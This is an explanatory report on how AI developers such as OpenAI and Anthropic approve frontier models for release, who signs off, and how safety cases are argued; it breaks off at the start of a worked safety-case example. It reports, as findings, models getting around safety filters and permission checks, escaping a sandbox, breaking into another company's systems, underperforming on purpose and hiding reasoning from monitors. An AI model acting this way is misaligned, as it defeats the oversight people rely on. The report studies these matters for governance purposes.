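# How AI models are approved as safe for release, and who must look for evidence against approval

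## What it means to certify an AI model as safe

Safety certification of an AI model is a formal conclusion, by its developer or an outside body, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train and offer to the public. These companies worry about a short list of severe harms: a model might help someone build a biological weapon, automate attacks on critical computer systems, or work against the people operating it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, defines severe harm to include any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

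A release decision concerns whether one version of a model is safe enough for a particular group of users, behind a particular set of safeguards, rather than whether the model is safe in general. What counts as safe enough differs with the user, even when the underlying model is the same. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone may use Fable, which blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser blocks, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it.

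### The developer's own conclusion

The word "certification" suggests an outside inspector, and cars have something like one. A federal agency crashes them with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, whereas the government has largely left the AI industry to police itself, the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. OpenAI's leadership also keeps the final decision, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of the developers' safety documents.

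The US government examines models before release, though developers' participation is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give agencies access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes this as voluntary oversight without licensing or preclearance.

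The word "voluntary" only loosely describes that summer's events. On 12 June an export control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way, a think tank that argues for mandatory vetting, objects that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. It says the order came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview with 20 partners during weeks of government testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* called this the first time a leading US developer had released a frontier model on the government's schedule. Officials can evidently delay or halt a release without issuing any certificate. In November 2026 a federal requirement to submit models for review was still only a bill, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory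 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### From the first test to monitoring after release

Developers differ in vocabulary and detail, but the work before and after a release usually follows the same order.

| Step | Who acts | What document results |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The developer's evaluation staff, with some outside testers | Test results; at OpenAI, a capability report |
| Safeguards | Engineering, security and policy staff | A description of the controls and of who gets access |
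| Tests of the safeguards | Red teams on the staff and outside it | Findings on how the controls fail; at OpenAI, a safeguards report |
| Written assessment | Subject experts on the staff | A draft argument about the remaining risk |
| Internal review | Colleagues or an advisory group | Comments or a recommendation |
| Sign-off | Executives with authority over releases | A recorded approval |
| Publication | The developer | A system card, sometimes with other reports |
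| Monitoring | Safety and incident-response staff | Incident reports and revised assessments |

In the capability tests, staff try to find out how much harm the model could do without its usual safeguards. They often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks those safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined automated tests with panels of experts who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable.

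Scores like these help determine whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold in this case was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could do this, and applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI has likewise treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It also regards the abilities revealed by any one attempt to draw them out as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

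The safeguards include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Other people then attack these safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than saying that none exists.

In the written assessment, experts have to turn the results into an argument. OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind adds a safety case once a model reaches a critical level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Colleagues and advisers comment on the assessment, and the executives then decide whether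 to accept the remaining risk.

Outsiders mostly see the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* traces one version of the term to Gursoy and Kakadiaris, who proposed system cards as scorecards for auditing automated decision-making in public policy. A frontier developer, by contrast, writes the card about its own product. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and includes weapons-related tests, reasons for the company's risk judgements, and scores on legal and medical tasks that a prospective customer might care about. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk of its models together. Each new system card then explains whether the new model changes that assessment.

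Conclusions can change after release. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also commits to reassess models covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting their risk has been materially undermined. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Incidents it had recently disclosed, involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, had made it less certain.

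### Tester, red team, reviewer, approver and auditor

Five roles appear in this sequence, and they are easy to confuse because one person or organisation may hold several.

A tester measures what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers.

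A red team tries to make a model or its safeguards fail, and a single success can matter more than a good average. Developers use the term loosely, however. For example, the experts whom Anthropic describes as red teaming Mythos 5.1 for biological risk also rated how useful the model was, which is closer to measurement.

A reviewer examines the reasoning and does not have to interact with the model. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report to external reviewers, it asks them to comment on the strength of the analysis and explain where they disagree.

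An approver has the authority to allow or stop a release. Reviewers and testers may heavily influence the approver, but their names are not on the decision.

An auditor checks whether an organisation did what it promised. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to examine whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The company excludes substantive outcomes from this review, so it could in principle pass in the same year that it released a dangerous model.

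Confusing the people who test a model with the people who approve it makes a release look better checked than it was. A system card's list of outside testers shows who took measurements, and perhaps that executives considered them, but not that anyone outside the company agreed with the decision to release the model. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside evaluators contributed to its risk determinations and its launch decision.

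### Internal use and public release

A company's staff may use a model for months before its public release, or use one that is never released. Approving internal use is a separate decision from approving release. The obvious worry with a public model is malicious customers, while much of the worry about internal use concerns the model itself. Anthropic says that AI systems used heavily within AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how those companies train and deploy successor systems, and to tamper with the evidence about their safety. Internal tools may also have fewer restrictions than products do.

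While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In still rarer cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

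The published commitments are less extensive for internal use. OpenAI applies its framework to internally deployed models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. It also promises to discuss in its next Risk Report whether certain internal deployments made in the interim still appear reasonable. Public scrutiny can therefore begin after a model is already in internal use.

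Many releases fall between the two. Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users and GPT-5.6 went first to 20 partners, so a reader can't tell much about who could use a model from the word "released" alone.

### Residual risk and contesting evidence

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If a model could help someone make a weapon, and filters stop nearly every attempt to get that help, the attempts that get through are part of the residual risk. Approving a release means accepting this risk. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after judging its risk of catastrophe in the chemical and biological category to be low "but still not negligible".

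OpenAI considers the probability and scale of harm, adds a safety margin, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk enough. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risk. Neither approach is a formula. OpenAI describes even the narrower decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold as a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence.

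Contesting evidence is evidence that a safety conclusion is false, or that the grounds for it do not support it. Suppose a tenant believes that her smoke alarm works because its green light is on. If she holds a smoking match under the alarm and hears nothing, she has evidence that it does not work. If she instead reads in the manual that the green light shows only that the power is connected, the alarm may still work, but she has lost her reason for believing that it does.

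Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. This disproved any earlier conclusion that the sandbox was secure, though Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

Weak grounds for approval are harder to notice, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. In a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test is a meaningful proxy for real-world success, partly because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work. The company's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming or deceiving anyone over the long term. Yet the model is among the most capable that Anthropic has tested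 at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the clean monitoring record somewhat weaker evidence of safety.

The same reasoning can also favour release. On a test of political influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Those reasons may be sound, but a developer that discounts alarming results because of flaws in a test must be equally willing to discount reassuring ones, and it matters who checks that it does so.

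### Who signs, and who looks for reasons not to sign

Every release raises the questions of who approves the model and who must look for evidence against approving it. Developers have given more thought to the first. Samadi reads their frameworks as presenting residual risk to authorised decision makers, which makes judgement open to review. However, the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

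The duty to look for evidence against approval is vaguer. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. It also asks for internal comments on its Risk Reports, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. These commitments bind the company as a whole but do not assign any particular person to make the case against approval. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek the views of outside experts but does not commit to doing so.

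When the people who build the safety argument also gather the evidence, it can happen that nobody looks for evidence against approval, even if everyone acts in good faith. The team decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when the results are good enough to write up, all while it has a draft to finish and probably a launch date to meet. Reviewers then work from the file the team has assembled. They can catch a poor inference in it, but they may not notice that a test is missing, and they may lack the time or computing power to run it themselves. The approver receives a document that several competent people have checked and may reasonably take the lack of serious objections as a good sign, although it is one only if somebody looked for them.

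There are good reasons to let the same team make the case for releasing a model and look for evidence against it. Its members know the model best, and a newcomer could waste weeks on dangers they have already ruled out. Developers also publish unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than its earlier Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and less honest under pressure than other recent models. It is harder to decide how much such findings should count. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed increases in some misaligned behaviours, including the ability to conceal sabotage, and stated that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. That judgement may well have been correct, but an outsider would have more reason to trust it after hearing from someone whose job was to argue the opposite.

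## Who approves a release inside the company

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one other officer. At both companies, advisers read the evidence first and directors can review the decision afterwards. Under the companies' written rules, the advisers cannot block a release at either company, and a release needs the directors' consent only in one unusual case, at Anthropic.

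### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for who decides at the company. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than the 50 deaths in the company's Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document cites an appendix of the older one for details of who decides on deployment.

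Staff first run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. They submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. If the group can't tell from the test results, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

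A model that reaches a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to the safeguards against it, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. It also assesses the residual risk and notes any limitations in the information. OpenAI doesn't say which job title is responsible for writing either report, so presumably the people who ran the tests and built the safeguards write them. Their duty to note limitations is the closest the procedure comes to requiring evidence against approval.

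The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Its options don't include refusing release outright, although a condition that the company can't meet would have the same effect. OpenAI also wants the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing risk. That advice is sensible for engineers choosing between two fixes, but less helpful to someone who suspects that the model should not be released at all.

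The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A recommendation therefore may not reflect the view of most members, and a member who objects too often could lose their place within a year. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some continuity.

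Many releases don't need this full process. It applies when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address, and the group decides when this is unclear. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it already has. An approval can therefore rest largely on the group's judgement about an earlier model, so it is important to check whether the new model differs enough to undermine that judgement.

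OpenAI records the reports that the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to reveal whether leadership followed the group's advice.

### The committee that can delay a launch

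OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, is above the chief executive. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024), the chief executive left the committee in September 2024, and the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

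The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the business. It has appointed Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He will attend meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer.

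Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the Board. The agreements from OpenAI's later restructuring give the committee more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, points out that they allow the committee to require measures against risk, including halting a release. The agreements also require the business to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, and they give the nonprofit sole power to appoint the business's directors.

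In either version, the committee intervenes when it sees a reason to. The framework does not require it to vote before a release, so a launch can go ahead either because the committee examined the evidence and was satisfied or because it never considered the release. The public may have no way to tell which happened.

The committee has used its powers at least once. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, that it had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The testimony shows that the committee can delay a release, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the chief executive strongly opposed the delay, because some delays may only give staff time to finish work that everyone agrees is necessary.

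Another board is also involved because of European law. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't say whether they could stop a European release that the chief executive had approved. Both the directors and the Safety and Security Committee see material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI must publish those changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

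### Anthropic's five steps

At Anthropic, the procedure attaches to the periodic Risk Report. Section 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has five steps:

1. Subject experts on the staff assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development.
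4. These two promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must approve the report as well.

The fourth step is useful because the staff's criticisms reach the directors along with the report. A director can see, for example, that three people thought a test was too easy and that the conclusion stayed the same. OpenAI's committee can demand reports, but the Preparedness Framework has no rule that automatically sends the committee critical comments. However, Anthropic's directors normally receive the report and criticisms after the approval, when the model may already be in use. Anthropic also doesn't require anyone to answer the comments one by one.

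The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy and settles questions about what it means. Giving one person all these duties helps ensure that someone with real authority knows the rules well and can't claim that compliance was another department's job. But it also means that the same person interprets the policy and decides whether a release complies with it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to the officer.

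Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two approvers disagree. Joint approval presumably means that either can block a release. How well the officer's approval works as a check then depends on how freely the officer can refuse the chief executive, and Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints the officer or whom the officer answers to.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors over time. According to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026), an April 2026 revision allowed the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and formally entitled it to regular briefings. The Trust can use these powers to learn more about a release that worries it, but the policy gives it no vote on the release except in the case described in the fifth step.

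Executives also have more discretion than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

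Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It has promised to delay if it has a clear lead with such a model but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. It may also choose to pause in any other case.

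The old rule also required judgement, because someone had to decide when a model had reached the next level. In February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As the thresholds become harder to measure, the rule constrains the two approvers less, and the decision depends more on who they are and what they have read.

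### Models released between two Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The next report may be six months away, so if Anthropic releases a model the week after a report comes out, something else has to cover that model in the meantime.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks the company has already analysed in public. The system card can contain this analysis. The policy doesn't require a new analysis for a model that is only slightly better than its predecessors, and Anthropic itself judges how big the difference is.

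The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions between reports. But the five steps apply to Risk Reports. For a separate analysis, the policy does not require the same round of comments or the same prompt notice to the Board and the Trust, though Anthropic may well do both anyway. The policy therefore requires its most careful procedure for a periodic document, even though Anthropic releases new models whenever they are ready.

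A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that if every release needed a full report, the reports would probably become shorter and more alike, and reviewers might start to skim them. In 2024 Anthropic found that repeating its assessments every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it relaxed the schedule. It now aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards. The drawback of the arrangement is that a reviewer with doubts about a particular model may not get to comment on a full report until the model has been in public use for months.

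### Marginal risk analysis

A marginal risk analysis is an argument that a developer's models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models already pose. Suppose a model could help a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, but a rival already sells a model that gives the same help and has weaker filters. The first model is still dangerous, but withholding it might prevent very little harm because anyone who wanted the help could get it from the rival.

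A marginal argument can be correct and still lead to a bad outcome, because each developer can point to the others and each release makes the next one look less significant. Anthropic therefore has extra requirements if it concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the Board and the Trust must approve.

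The policy does not define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. The officer is also one of the two people who would otherwise decide alone, and so has a large say in whether they need anyone else's permission. The Board and the Trust would still see the report afterwards and could object that they should have had a vote.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. None of these conditions involves a vote by the directors, so the decision stays with leadership. The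 Safety Advisory Group also weighs the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, so its recommendation can depend on how much risk a model adds to what already exists, even if no one formally lowers a standard.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff; no author named | Subject experts on the staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, chosen by leadership | Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders |
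| What the approvers read | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports go to the group, whose recommendation goes to leadership | The Risk Report and the comments on it |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What directors can do | Review a decision, delay or halt a release, or reverse the decision | Examine the decision, report and internal comments after approval |
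| When directors must approve | No case specified in the Preparedness Framework | When marginal risk analysis plays a major role; the Trust must approve too |
| What employees can see | A summary on request, with limits | The unredacted report for at least 200 people; a minimally redacted one for all regular-clearance staff |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Five other large developers were generally vaguer about who decides in the frameworks they published in 2025. They may have changed their procedures since.

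Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires the appropriate corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. The February 2025 version mentioned several internal councils that might review the company's response when a model neared such a level, but it did not designate one person to sign.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* leaves the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. It does not specify who is on the team.

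Microsoft is more specific and gives the final decision on a release to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk.

Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, evaluators report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that developed it. Senior leaders then review the safeguard tests as part of deciding whether to release the model, but the framework does not make clear who decides if they disagree.

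xAI's *Risk Management Framework* assigns "risk owners" to areas such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A risk owner is responsible for reducing a danger, which is different from having the authority to stop a release because of it, and the framework leaves that authority unclear.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and shelved a successor. These two decisions ought to show how its release procedure works in practice.

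The decisions followed a serious accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. Astra was not involved in the accident, but in early August new test results led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

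On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence of capability was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took over a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

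OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its restrictions on cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Filters and account monitoring are meant to catch much of what the model does not refuse. OpenAI also recreated conditions like those of the July incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

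OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, also included evidence against the safety conclusion. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These findings matter to the safety conclusion because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

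That answer may be right, because a model that almost never misbehaves needs less watching, and the monitors were a second layer of protection. But, as with Mythos 5.1, a good record is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding misbehavior. It would help to know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether any of its members disagreed.

Both announcements use "we" throughout, and neither names the person who approved the release or reports the group's advice. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. The announcements also don't mention a vote by the Safety and Security Committee, so they don't establish whether the committee formally cleared Astra or chose not to intervene.

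Someone evidently judged that Astra's safeguards were enough for release, but OpenAI has not said who. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but no new version seems to have appeared before Astra's release or by the middle of November. OpenAI did publish *Path to Astra*, which describes the two dangers its safeguards had to cover (criminals using the model and the model acting without authorisation) and the measures against each. The decision to go ahead may have been fair after weeks of delay and stronger controls, but it was important enough that OpenAI should have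 said who made it.

The evidence for a release can also change after the decision. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card explaining that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The appendix now gave results on the new versions. Corrections like this are welcome, but later readers of the card may not see the same evidence as the people who approved the model.

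Less is public about the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release it had planned for October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. At the start of September, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for, among other things, reliably staying within its scope.

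These accounts don't identify who made the decision. OpenAI discussed the episode again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. This is looser than the Preparedness Framework, under which the group reviews every covered deployment, although the new wording may also cover decisions other than public releases.

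The shelving is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, even one already scheduled. It is much weaker evidence of the advisers' influence, because the chief executive may also have wanted to wait after seeing the results, in which case the decision did not test the procedure. A better test would be a case in which the advisers wanted to wait and the chief executive did not, but neither of the September decisions is publicly known to have involved that disagreement.

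### Whether one executive should have the last word

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. The leadership does have this power, and the rules on appointments make the criticism stronger. The chief executive's office chooses the group's members, decides each year whether to keep them, and can go ahead without asking them. The same office is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, so it has strong reasons to hope that the group finds nothing wrong.

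There is a serious case for leaving the decision with one executive. When a committee votes to approve something, each member can assume that another member checked the difficult part, and after an accident it may be hard to establish who was responsible. An executive who signs alone can't make that assumption or share the responsibility. OpenAI's leadership also controls the budget for safeguards, so the person who hears that a filter is too weak can pay to fix it or move the launch date, while an adviser with a veto could only block the release until someone else acted.

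Leadership's power to act without the group can also favour caution, because it lets leadership withdraw a model overnight when something goes wrong. If every decision needed the group's agreement, a divided group could delay a withdrawal as easily as a release. The company could avoid this by giving the group a veto over releases only. But the group's members would then be making the decision themselves, and they might come under the same commercial pressure that makes people distrust the chief executive's judgement.

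Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an override. The argument for a single accountable executive depends on someone being able to find out later what the executive knew and chose to disregard. Anthropic partly provides for this by sending the staff's comments to its directors along with the decision. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and its committee can ask to see it, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require leadership to write down why it rejected a recommendation or to tell the committee that it did. A chief executive could therefore overrule the group and release the model the next day without the directors who have the power to stop the release knowing about the disagreement.

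## The written safety argument and how it can be attacked

The executives who approve a release rely mostly on documents their staff write, and the most demanding of these is the safety case. Engineers in other safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

A safety case does not have to rule out every danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer can therefore honestly argue that a model is safe enough even if it might one day contribute to a disaster.

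### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case begins with the top claim, the conclusion that its authors want readers to accept. "The model is safe" is too vague to argue for, so the authors specify the system, the users and the harm. They then divide the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keep dividing until each one is narrow enough for a test result, an inspection record or an expert's judgement to support it directly. The finished argument branches down from the top claim to the evidence.

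The inference from sub-claims to the claim they support needs as much scrutiny as the sub-claims themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its model offline. The paper divides this into three sub-claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. All three could be true and the process could still take more than a week if staff waited between steps. The paper therefore adds a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay, so that critics can question this condition too.

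Side-claims like this can make the steps between claims deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. The step from evidence to a claim can't be deductive, because a test only makes a claim more or less probable. Someone has to decide how probable a claim must be to be treated as true in the rest of the argument.

That decision should depend on how much the evidence has added. If reviewers were 90 per cent sure that a model could not do something before a test and 91 per cent sure after it, the test added one percentage point. A safety case that reports only the 91 per cent makes the test look far more useful than it was, so Barrett and colleagues recommend looking at the change in probability.

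Developers writing a safety case also have to decide where its argument applies. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and list the operating conditions under which they claim it is safe. If they draw the boundary too tightly, no one is responsible for some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for things they can't control. Engineers also usually concentrate on harm from the intended use of a system and set deliberate misuse aside. AI developers can't do this when they write about weapons, because chatbots aren't sold for making weapons and a case that considered only intended use would leave that risk out entirely.

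### A hypothetical case about biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, M, to the public. Tests have not ruled out that M could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the developer can't argue that M is incapable of this harm, which Barrett and colleagues call an inability argument. The developer instead makes a control argument, that the safeguards will stop M from doing harm even if it has the ability.

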